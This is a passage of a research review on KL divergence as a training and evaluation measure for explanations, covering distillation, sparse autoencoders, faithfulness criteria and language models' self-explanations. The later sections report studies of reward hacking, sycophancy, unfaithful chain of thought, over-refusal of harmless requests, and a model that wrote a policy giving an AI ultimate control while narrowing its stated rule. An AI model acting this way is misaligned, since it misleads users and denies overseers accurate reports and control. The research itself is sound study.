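The same question applies to whole networks in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's probabilities, usually with forward KL as the loss. A student has its own weights, so it has more freedom than an SAE in a frozen model to produce the same output through a different computation.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a small KL between two models does not guarantee that they represent inputs similarly. In a simple version of their construction, two classifiers place each image on a circle, at the position of its label. The order of labels around the circle is cat, dog, car, plane in the first classifier and cat, car, dog, plane in the second. Each label's logit is a scale factor s times the cosine of the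 angle between the image and that label.

Both classifiers label a cat picture "cat", but the first puts "car" opposite "cat" on the circle, making it the least likely label, while the second puts "dog" there. No linear transformation can turn one arrangement into the other, because linear transformations keep opposite points opposite. Yet the KL between the classifiers is 0.18 at s = 2, 0.033 at s = 5 and 0.0005 at s = 10. The positions on the circle stay the same, and the KL falls only because both classifiers give "cat" so much of the probability that their disagreement about the other labels adds almost nothing to it.

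Nielsen and colleagues show that if the KL is exactly zero on all inputs and the representations use all the available dimensions, the two final representations must be the same up to a linear transformation. Even then, earlier layers could compute that representation in different ways. Nielsen and colleagues also observed large differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed similarly well. They define another distance between distributions, based on log-probabilities, for which closeness does limit how different the representations can be. In the circle example, the log-probabilities differ greatly at s = 10. For a cat picture, "dog" is 10 nats more likely than "car" in the first classifier and 10 nats less likely in the second.

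The theorem applies to distillation and to any explanation that includes its own trained network. It doesn't apply directly to end-to-end SAEs, because the frozen layers after the SAE can't rearrange their labels.

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, try to give students more of the teacher's computation by adding a second term to the KL loss:

loss = T² · KL(teacher || student) + λ · (1 − similarity of their heat maps)

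T is the temperature, and the heat maps are usually Grad-CAM maps for the label the teacher predicts. In the table, a ResNet-18 student learns from a ResNet-34 teacher on ImageNet. Agreement is the share of test images for which both models predict the same label.

| Training images per class | Accuracy, KL only | Accuracy, with heat maps | Agreement, KL only | Agreement, with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
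| 50 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 63.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| All | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% |

The heat maps helped a lot when data was scarce but hardly at all when it was plentiful. With enough images, the student seems to learn from the outputs alone nearly everything that affects agreement on similar images.

### Unfamiliar inputs

If the bird and background always match in the test images, comparing outputs can't distinguish a teacher that uses the bird from a student that uses the background. Suppose both give a picture of a water bird on water a 95% chance of being a water bird, so the KL is zero. On a picture of a water bird on land, the teacher still gives 95% but the student gives 5%, and the KL is 2.65 nats.

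Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this with a teacher trained to focus on birds. During distillation every bird appeared on its usual background, and the test images reversed the pairing. Across four types of student network, KL alone gave 55–59% agreement with the teacher on the reversed images, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Adding the heat maps raised agreement to 64–69%. The students' decisions improved, not only their maps, which is good evidence that they had learned to use the birds more.

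The students' accuracy on these images also rose, from 20–28% to 32–38%. These figures are low partly because the teacher was unreliable too. If accuracy and agreement cover the same images, the teacher must have been wrong on at least 35% of them. Agreement is the better measure here because a perfect copy of the teacher would have made the same mistakes.

Longer training and blending pairs of images also improved agreement when the students learned from KL alone. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues see this as support for an earlier hypothesis that KL could be enough with long enough training. Blended images partly separate birds from their usual backgrounds, so the outputs for them carry information that outputs for ordinary images lack. The choice of inputs may therefore matter as much as the loss.

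In a harder test, a student learned from an ImageNet teacher using only photographs of scenes. On ImageNet, the student agreed with the teacher on 16.7% of images, or 22.1% with heat maps. A network of the same kind trained on ImageNet labels, without any teacher, agreed with the teacher on 75.5%.

Researchers have done less of this testing with SAEs. Braun and colleagues trained and evaluated their SAEs on text from the same source. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on short passages failed on longer ones. Chen, Engels and Tegmark tested Gemma-2-2B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The original model scored 49.3%. Inserting the SAE lowered the score to 44.2%, and adapting the model raised it only to 45.8%.

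Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a formal guarantee for new inputs. They first collect the features that an SAE uses on one sample of text, then bound the original model's average loss by adding up four quantities measured on a second sample:

- the loss of the model with the SAE inserted and restricted to those features
- the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE
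- a penalty for inputs that need other features
- an allowance for sampling error

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained useful bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, where "useful" means better than guessing uniformly among all tokens. This standard is easy to meet, because uniform guessing among about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, while GPT-2 Small's actual loss was about 4.5 bits in Braun and colleagues' tests. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also limit their claim to predictive behaviour and exclude the causal meaning of individual features.

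The penalty for missing features comes closest to testing unfamiliar inputs, but the guarantee assumes that new text comes from the same distribution as the text used to measure the bound. A stronger test would train standard, end-to-end and downstream-matched SAEs (the last trained to match later layers) on ordinary web text, then measure their KL on code, other languages and much longer passages. If the end-to-end SAE depends on computation that works only for familiar text, its KL should rise faster than the downstream-matched SAE's.

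## Whether a score used in training can still measure faithfulness

When researchers train an explanation to minimise output divergence, a low divergence afterwards shows that the optimisation worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful. The same is true of LKDA's agreement score.

Goodhart's law describes the general problem. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

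Suppose researchers choose words from a review by a method that doesn't use KL, and those words reproduce the classifier's output. This is reasonable evidence that the words matter, because a selection of words would rarely encode the answer by chance. Training on KL searches a huge number of possible explanations for ones that score well, so it can also find selections that merely encode the answer.

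The harm from training on a score depends on how far the score can diverge from the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that choosing higher scores still helps if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the score. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation stops helping and eventually makes things worse. An explainer that trains its own predictor is at greater risk than one that relies on a frozen model, because the predictor can learn a code shared with the explainer.

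### The reply that performance is the goal

Braun and colleagues raise Goodhart's law as an objection to their own end-to-end SAEs. They reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise measures of this directly, including KL divergence.

The reply works if the aim is to find a small set of features that preserves the model's output on ordinary text. Low KL on new text is then the goal itself, so optimising it can't improve the score without also advancing the goal. The reply also justifies preferring the SAE with the lower KL when two SAEs use the same number of features.

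But the reply is circular when someone wants to know how the model reached its output, because it relies on the claim that reproducing performance amounts to explaining it, which the critics deny. Braun and colleagues added a loss term for later layers, which they would not have needed if reproducing performance were enough.

KL can still be good evidence of faithfulness when training didn't use it. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues, who changed a model's activations and used KL only to measure the effect on its output. Changes along SAE features affected the output more than changes along directions from a standard statistical decomposition.

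### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Using a criterion that played no part in training avoids Goodhart's law, but researchers still have to choose the criterion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe each criterion through three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They sort eight existing criteria into three families:

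- Correspondence: the importance scores should predict how the output changes.
- Dependence: disturbing the important features should change the output. Comprehensiveness belongs here.
- Retained support: the important features should be enough to keep the output, or changing the others should make no difference. Sufficiency belongs here.

KL between the full output and the explanation's output is not among the eight, but it fits the third family.

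In their example, the criteria conflict even for one model and one input. The model gives its predicted class a probability of 100% when all four features are on. Switching off only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers this by 60, 15, 10 or 5 percentage points, respectively. Three explanations score the features differently, and each selects its two highest-scoring features. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting the four drops. The KL column is calculated from the model's output when only the selected features are on.

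| Features selected | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Forward KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 3.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

A different explanation scores best on each of the first three criteria. KL gives the same result as sufficiency, so training on KL would select features 2 and 3 and leave out feature 1, which has by far the largest effect on its own. Shanklin and colleagues built this model to produce the conflict, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

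They argue that most such disagreements are not measurement errors. A list of words can mean either that the prediction depended on those words or that those words were enough to produce it, and the criteria test different claims. They recommend deciding which meaning applies based on how the explanation will be used, then reporting which criterion was chosen and why.

When US lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method that divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved profile's score among the applicant's characteristics, then names the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to credit history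 and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit-use figure is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking characteristics by their individual effects isn't a general solution either. If a penalty applies when either of two characteristics is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so each has an individual effect of zero. The right method depends on whether the notice should divide responsibility for the refusal or help the applicant find something to correct. A notice generator trained on KL would serve a third purpose by listing characteristics that are enough to reproduce the refusal.

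Researchers can measure whether training on one criterion also improves scores on others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines "faithfulness gain transfer" as the score after training minus the score before, on a criterion not used in training. The paper applies this measure to reasoning written by language models, but the same subtraction would work for a KL-trained explainer.

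### Scoring the explanation that people see

An evaluation can also go wrong by scoring something other than the explanation. Concept methods usually show people a set of concepts with an importance score for each. To evaluate an explanation, the ICE method rebuilds the network's activations from the concepts and runs the final layer on the result, without using the importance scores. FACE computes its KL in the same way, so a low KL doesn't show whether its ranking of concepts is right.

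Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a simpler evaluation called SURF. It multiplies each concept's strength in the image by its importance and sums the products to score each class. They argue that the calculation should be simple because it represents what a reader must do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction.

Three evaluations were tested on explanations whose quality was known in advance. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 types of object. The perfect explanation used the weights of the classifier's final layer, the second had random importance scores, and the third had random scores and random concepts. The table gives the total variation between the explanation's probabilities and the classifier's, where 0 is a perfect match, with agreement on the top label in brackets.

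| Evaluation | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Random importance and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |

ConceptSHAP, another earlier method, trains a network with about a million parameters to turn concepts back into activations. In the version shown, the training loss was cross-entropy against the classifier's probabilities, which is equivalent to forward KL here. Random concepts scored far higher than the perfect explanation. The perfect explanation's low score probably reflects poor training, but the high score for random concepts is more worrying, because it shows that a powerful network trained on KL can make a meaningless explanation look faithful.

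SURF was bound to give the perfect explanation a perfect score because its formula has the same form as the final layer. The test is therefore better evidence against the other two evaluations than for SURF. SURF's middle result also shows that agreement on the top label can mean little, since random importance scores gave the right label 97.5% of the time but almost entirely wrong probabilities.

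Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven existing methods, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Total variation | Same top label |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven is faithful, which is too harsh on some of them. CRAFT's importance scores measure how sensitive the output is to each concept. A reader may take them as a ranking, but SURF treats them as weights in a sum. Such scores could rank the concepts correctly and still produce badly wrong probabilities when used as weights. As in the lending example, whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it is meant to show.

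Kumar and Ahuja also say that KL can compare SAEs with one another but can't measure faithfulness in absolute terms. That is true of faithfulness to the reasons behind a prediction, but for the predicted probabilities, Pinsker's inequality uses KL to put an absolute limit on how far two distributions can differ.

### A better average fit, a worse explanation

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) show that two reasonable scores can rank methods in opposite orders on real data. They study formulas that explain one prediction as a weighted sum of a few yes-or-no features, and measure two kinds of error on random variations of the input:

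- Fidelity error is the average squared gap between the formula and the model, divided by four.
- Relevance error uses only the variations for which the formula gives the same value as for the original input. In classification, it is the share of these that the model labels differently from the original.

LIME fits its formula to the whole neighbourhood of an input. Koriche and colleagues also minimise fidelity error, but they require the formula to match the model's output exactly on the input being explained, which they call anchoring. They compared the methods on small neural networks trained on 16 datasets. For each dataset they explained ten inputs, using five features per formula and 5,000 variations per input. The table shows results for four of the datasets, with the anchored formulas found by an exact solver. Lower values are better throughout.

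| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult (income) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Postoperative patients | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.142 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets, but it had the higher relevance error on 15 and tied on the other. The errors vary a lot between inputs, so the result for any one dataset is uncertain, but the pattern across datasets is hard to dismiss. LIME's formula failed to match the model's output for the explained input in all 160 tasks. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, the anchored methods did better with 100 variations than LIME did with 100,000.

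They also prove that for anchored formulas, a low fidelity error guarantees a low relevance error. In the main experiment, each feature keeps its original value with a probability of about 73%, so all five features in the formula keep theirs in about 21% of variations. In those variations, the formula gives the same value as for the original input, which anchoring makes equal to the model's original output, so its error is the relevance error. Since these variations make up at least 21% of the average, the relevance error can be at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, times the fidelity error. LIME's formulas aren't anchored, and on one dataset their relevance error was 5.2 times their fidelity error.

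A guarantee like this addresses Goodhart's law well because it covers every anchored formula, including those that training produces. But there is no comparable guarantee that a low KL divergence means the explanation and the prediction come from the same computation.

### An evaluation plan for a KL-trained explainer

Without such a guarantee, researchers need evidence that the loss didn't train for. Suppose an explainer picks ten words from a 200-word film review, and a predictor that trains alongside it uses those words to reproduce a frozen classifier's probabilities. Five checks would catch different failures:

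1. Measure KL on new reviews, including some from a different website, and report the 95th percentile as well as the average. This catches an explainer that has memorised its training reviews or works only on familiar text. It doesn't catch a code, which can work just as well on new reviews.
2. Score the selected words with an evaluator that never trained on the explainer's selections. Like EVAL-X, the evaluator should learn from random selections, but it should predict the classifier's probabilities instead of the true labels, and it should often see only about ten words. If KL is much higher than with the explainer's own predictor, the selection probably carries a code.
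3. Run the frozen classifier on the ten words alone, then on the review without them, filling the gaps with words from other reviews. Retention catches words that can't reproduce the output. Removal catches words that can, but that the classifier didn't need.
4. Repeat the second and third checks with ten random words from each review. This catches good scores that any ten words would get, perhaps because the classifier is robust to missing text. Each model needs its own random baseline, which saliency guided training's tests on text lacked.
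5. Train the explainer from five random seeds. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures stability as the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs. Two random choices of ten words from 200 share half a word on average, so an overlap near that level means that the loss leaves the choice almost entirely open.

The invented results below show how the checks work together. One explainer is sound, one uses a code, and one picks from many words, any of which would have been enough.

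| Measurement | Sound | Code | Many sufficient words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL with own predictor, training reviews | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | – |
| KL with own predictor, new reviews | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 | – |
| KL with independent evaluator | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| KL with classifier, ten words alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KL with classifier, ten words removed | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
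| Words shared between seeds | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The code looks best on the training score but scores the same as random words under the independent evaluator. The third explainer does well until the removal test, where removing its chosen words barely changes the prediction. Its explanations are accurate if they claim only that those words are enough to produce the prediction, but wrong if they claim that the prediction depended on those particular words.

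The evaluator stays independent only as long as nobody uses its score to choose or adjust the explainer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with a reward based on surface features of its answers, and used another score to detect whether the model was exploiting those features. That score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training. Afterwards, almost every answer scored close to 0.99 and almost every answer was wrong, so the score no longer distinguished good answers from bad. The paper concludes that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the score used in training. Researchers who revise the explainer after seeing the evaluator's results should therefore test the new version with new reviews and a new evaluator that is built differently.

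## Whether the approach extends to explanations written by language models

A written explanation such as "I don't help people break the law" can be used in a KL loss only through the predictions that a person or machine makes from reading it.

The reader sees the explanation and a related question, and gives each possible answer y a probability q(y). If the model answers y, the reader's score is log q(y). Averaged over the model's answers, this score is the negative cross-entropy, so raising the average lowers forward KL by the same amount as long as the model's behaviour stays fixed. The question must differ from the one the model's explanation addresses, because an explanation of an answer usually reveals that answer.

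Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of the time when someone asks how door locks work, and 80% of the time when a novelist asks how a burglar would open one. The vague rule in the table is "I always put safety first", and the specific rule is "I explain how locks work but not how to defeat them, even in fiction."

| What the reader has seen | Predicted refusals, how locks work | Predicted refusals, burglar | Average log score | Average KL |
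|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | 40% | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Vague rule | 40% | 60% | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Specific rule | 10% | 70% | −0.37 | 0.02 |

The vague rule makes the reader expect more refusals on both questions. This improves the reader's prediction on the second question but worsens it about as much on the first, so the rule barely reduces the overall divergence. The specific rule removes about 90% of it.

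The score also depends on the reader. A good explanation adds little if the reader already knows the chatbot well, and a reader trained alongside the chatbot could learn a private code with it, as the jointly trained predictors did.

### How much explanations help without special training

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what readers gain from the explanations that language models already give. They turned records from seven datasets, such as descriptions of heart patients, into questions with two possible answers. Each of 18 models released in 2025 answered a question and explained its answer. Five language models then acted as readers and predicted its answer to a similar question, usually one that differed in one or two features. Their measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

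NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the readers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, for an NSG of 0.3. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But it chose to swerve when the men and women swapped places.

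NSG counts right and wrong guesses, so it isn't a rescaled KL divergence. When a reader's confidence in the right answer rises from 55% to 95%, the log score improves by 0.55 nats, but NSG doesn't change.

Mayne and colleagues also gave readers explanations written by other models that had chosen the same answer. A model's own explanations were more helpful for predicting its answers, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model itself as well as general knowledge of the task. But an explanation can help readers predict answers without naming what caused them. If income and postcode usually change together, an explanation that names the postcode can help readers predict a model that uses income. Questions that differ in only a few features reduce this risk, because income or postcode will often change without the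 other.

### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model so that its descriptions of itself agree with its behaviour. The model gets one prompt about how it handles some kind of request and another that makes such a request, and it answers each without access to its answer to the other. A consistency function scores how well the description fits the behaviour, and reinforcement learning (RL), which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, raises that score. Explanation training changes the description to fit the behaviour, behaviour training does the reverse, and mixed training does both.

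In their first task, the consistency function is a log score. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, but told it the chances for only 50 of them. Explanation training then used 40 of the others. The model stated a coin's chance of heads, and its reward was the average log-probability that this number assigned to a sequence of its own flips. If 62 of 100 flips are heads, stating 0.62 scores −0.66, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.94. The last two scores fall below the best score by 0.03 and 0.28, which are the KL divergences between the observed flips and the stated chances.

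Pres and colleagues compared the stated chances with the model's own flips using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always stating the average. On the 40 training coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten coins left out of explanation training, it reached 0.64, about the same as for a model that had been given the correct chances for the other 90 coins (0.62). This is good evidence that the model learned to report its own behaviour on new cases. Here a formula turns each explanation into a prediction, so the prediction depends only on the explanation.

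The same experiment also uses the KL penalty common in RL, which penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself on the same prompts. If the lock chatbot used to refuse the burglar question 80% of the time and now refuses it 60%, the penalty is KL((0.8, 0.2) || (0.6, 0.4)) = 0.09. This calculation doesn't include the model's explanations, so a model with a penalty of zero can still describe itself falsely. Pres and colleagues use the penalty to keep the coin flips from changing while the descriptions improve.

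### Rules about refusals

In their second task, Pres and colleagues use the average verdict of eight jurors as the reward, instead of KL between a reader's predictions and the model's behaviour. The model writes a rule for a category of sensitive requests, such as those about privacy. The jurors are copies of the model, each instructed to favour or reject a different ethical theory, and they judge whether a response follows the rule. Pres and colleagues first had the jurors estimate how likely each response was under the rule, which would have been closer to a log score. But the probabilities varied too little to guide training, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether the rule predicted it. Pres and colleagues regard it as their biggest limitation that the reward can no longer be interpreted as measuring how well the rule predicts responses.

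They evaluated the rules in two ways. In the first, a separate model predicted refusals on 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rule. In the second, that model wrote new requests that the trained model should refuse under the rule, and they checked whether it did. The accuracies listed below for predictions with the rule are calculated from the reported NSG scores and the accuracies without it.

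| Training | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | NSG | Refused when the rule said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 71% | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanation | 73.2% | 95% | 0.81 | 92% |
| Behaviour | 78.5% | 72% | −0.29 | 62% |

Behaviour training lowered NSG, but the rules were about as useful for prediction as before. NSG fell because the model had become more conventional, so the reader could predict it more accurately without the rules.

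The rise from 36% to 92% probably overstates the improvement, because the test requests came from the rules themselves. After explanation training, one rule prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and the resulting test request asked how to engineer a highly lethal virus, a request that most safety-trained models would refuse. The 400 borderline requests avoid this problem because they didn't depend on the rules.

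Even there, a rule can predict well without describing how the model treats the topic. One request was for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The original model wrote the policy, although the jurors found this inconsistent with its stated rule. After explanation training it still wrote the policy, but its rule for requests about human control over AI now excluded only unrelated harms, such as instructions for hacking credit cards. The jurors then judged its response fully consistent with its rule. A reader could infer from such a rule that the model complies with almost everything short of serious crime, which may be true, but the rule doesn't address AI control. Researchers could test how much the details matter by comparing the accuracy of readers given the rule with that of readers given only the model's overall refusal rate.

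Behaviour training reduced successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%, and mixed training reduced them to 3.5%. Behaviour training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The drop in successful attacks is an improvement in safety, but it doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. A baseline that rewarded responses the model endorsed, without reference to any rule, did slightly better than behaviour training when the separate model wrote requests from the rules.

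The results also depend on the training requests. Qwen3-8B complied with most of them, so its jurors had little evidence of where a refusal rule should apply, and its explanations became only slightly more predictive. Without safeguards, models drifted towards giving "be safe" as the explanation for everything, which is consistent with almost any response.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps a reader

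*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies a similar idea to chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The method adds a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to a question. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. The reward depends on whether the prediction is right, so this method doesn't minimise KL either.

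With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training raised the reader's score for detecting the influence of cues by about 35 points. On more varied questions, such as the same question about a different object, accuracy rose by only 2 points, and the gains didn't extend to cues against an answer. One possible reason is that the model learned to mention a familiar type of cue more than to report its reasons in general. When its reasoning misled the reader, Hase and Potts had the model rewrite the reasoning to state the cue's influence, then trained it on the rewritten text.

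### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model can learn to explain its current behaviour from explanations of its past behaviour. They asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints, and trained it to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The correct explanations came from the model's behaviour before training and never changed. The loss was:

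cross-entropy on the explanations + λ · KL( original answers || current answers )

The KL term is the same kind of drift penalty that Self-CTRL uses. It reduced changes in behaviour but didn't eliminate them, so the fixed explanations were no longer right for every question. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% on a moral judgement task and 63% on a refusal task. Without the KL term, explanations instead matched the old behaviour better than the new.

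To examine the cause, Guo and colleagues copied internal activations from one question to another, one layer and word position at a time. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the KL term. Some correlation is expected because both prompts contain the same question. The higher correlation is stronger evidence of faithfulness than accurate prediction alone, because it suggests that the explanation and the answer use the same internal information.

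It is less clear when this effect occurs. When Guo and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training explanations, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% of them agreed with the model's current behaviour. Yet it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model whose correct explanations matched Qwen's on only 53% of questions. Random errors may do more damage than another model's systematic differences, but the experiments don't show whether they do.

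### Matching reasons to measured importance

Researchers can also compare a model's explanations with its answers without using a reader. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama models to answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They estimated how much each word of the question influenced the answer and each explanation, then compared the two rankings of words with Spearman correlation. They used the best-matching and worst-matching explanations as a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one output over another. The loss therefore contains no KL divergence between the two sets of influence estimates.

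For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the average correlation before training was 0.32 for the best of the five explanations and 0.05 for the worst. Training raised the correlation, and the gains carried over to other sets of questions but not between LIME and integrated gradients, the two methods for estimating influence. If the explanations had come to reflect what the model used, the correlation should have improved at least somewhat under both methods. The training may instead have fitted the peculiarities of one method.

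The comparison also leaves out what the explanation says. An explanation could depend on the word "windy" as strongly as the answer does and still make a false claim about it. Admoni and colleagues therefore call their measure self-consistency and treat faithfulness as the broader concept.

### Altering the reasoning

Agreement between a chain of thought and an answer can't establish that the reasoning produced the answer. As *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, a justification made up afterwards can be just as consistent with the answer. To test this, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

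Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, build this test into training. A second model makes a small change that breaks the reasoning, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and the loss rewards a different answer:

loss = task loss − λ · KL( answer given original reasoning || answer given altered reasoning )

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of correct answers that changed after such an edit rose from 22.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.1%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. The loss rewards almost exactly what the share of changed answers measures, so Goodhart's law applies. Types of edit that training had never used provide better evidence, since they changed 64% to 76% of answers. Here the edits change the reasoning itself, so the result bears on whether the answer depends on the text.

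Maximising KL, unlike minimising it, can keep rewarding a model after its answer has already changed. If the original reasoning gives an answer 90% probability and the altered reasoning gives it 1%, the KL is 3.8. Lowering that 1% to 0.01% raises the KL to 8.0, even though the model already rarely gave that answer. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) rejects KL maximisation for a related training problem because the reward has no upper limit and a model could exploit it in this way. *CASE* (2026) avoids the problem by pairing the original and altered reasoning with specific answers and training the model to give those answers.

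Akter and colleagues' loss also penalises a model that corrects the broken step without saying so. Such a model is more reliable, but its written reasoning no longer explains its answer. The value of the penalty depends on whether people need the right answer or need to monitor how the model reached it.

KL has been unreliable as a measure of this dependence too. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B reported the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. When the reasoning was hidden from each model as it answered, the KL was smaller for Qwen, although hiding it should change the output more for a model that relies on its reasoning. A second KL measure, computed with the question hidden instead, varied with how certain the model was of its answer. Jia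 and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients. They train for faithfulness without a KL loss, by limiting how updates can strengthen the direct route from question to answer.

### When consistency entrenches bad behaviour

A model can also behave badly in a consistent way. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained faults into open-weight models and then applied seven methods for training a model to be consistent. Five of the methods generate new answers to train on, for instance by choosing the answer the model is most confident in. The other two train the model to respond to a prompt the same way with or without a misleading cue, by matching either its answers or its internal activations to those it produces without the cue.

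| Fault | Runs where generated answers reduced it | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misconduct after narrow training | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy (confirming users' wrong answers) | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

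Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. If a model is already sycophantic without the cue, it has more sycophancy to copy from its own answers.

Africa and Mani's controls complicate this account. Training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking but didn't increase sycophancy, so selecting or revising answers seems to matter for sycophancy. But training on answers chosen by an outside reward model produced the same overall pattern as the consistency methods, so the effect isn't specific to self-agreement. For the Llama models, the increase in sycophancy averaged 19.8 points in base models and was close to zero in versions already tuned to follow instructions.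 Africa and Mani induced all these faults artificially, so naturally occurring ones may respond differently.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports another failure, in models that answer questions about images. Rewarding answers only when they were correct and matched the reasoning helped keep answers and reasoning consistent. But the models came to rely on easy strategies, such as following a correct caption in the prompt, instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

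Africa and Mani's results show that agreement doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model that says "I agree with users even when they are wrong", and does so, explains itself faithfully but still has a serious fault. The results don't show that explanation training entrenches such faults, because none of the seven methods compares a model's behaviour with its description of that behaviour. Explanation training could expose a fault like this or hide it behind a narrower rule, as in the AI control example. Researchers could test this by applying Self-CTRL to the sycophantic models and checking whether they report the sycophancy, stop showing it or describe it more vaguely.
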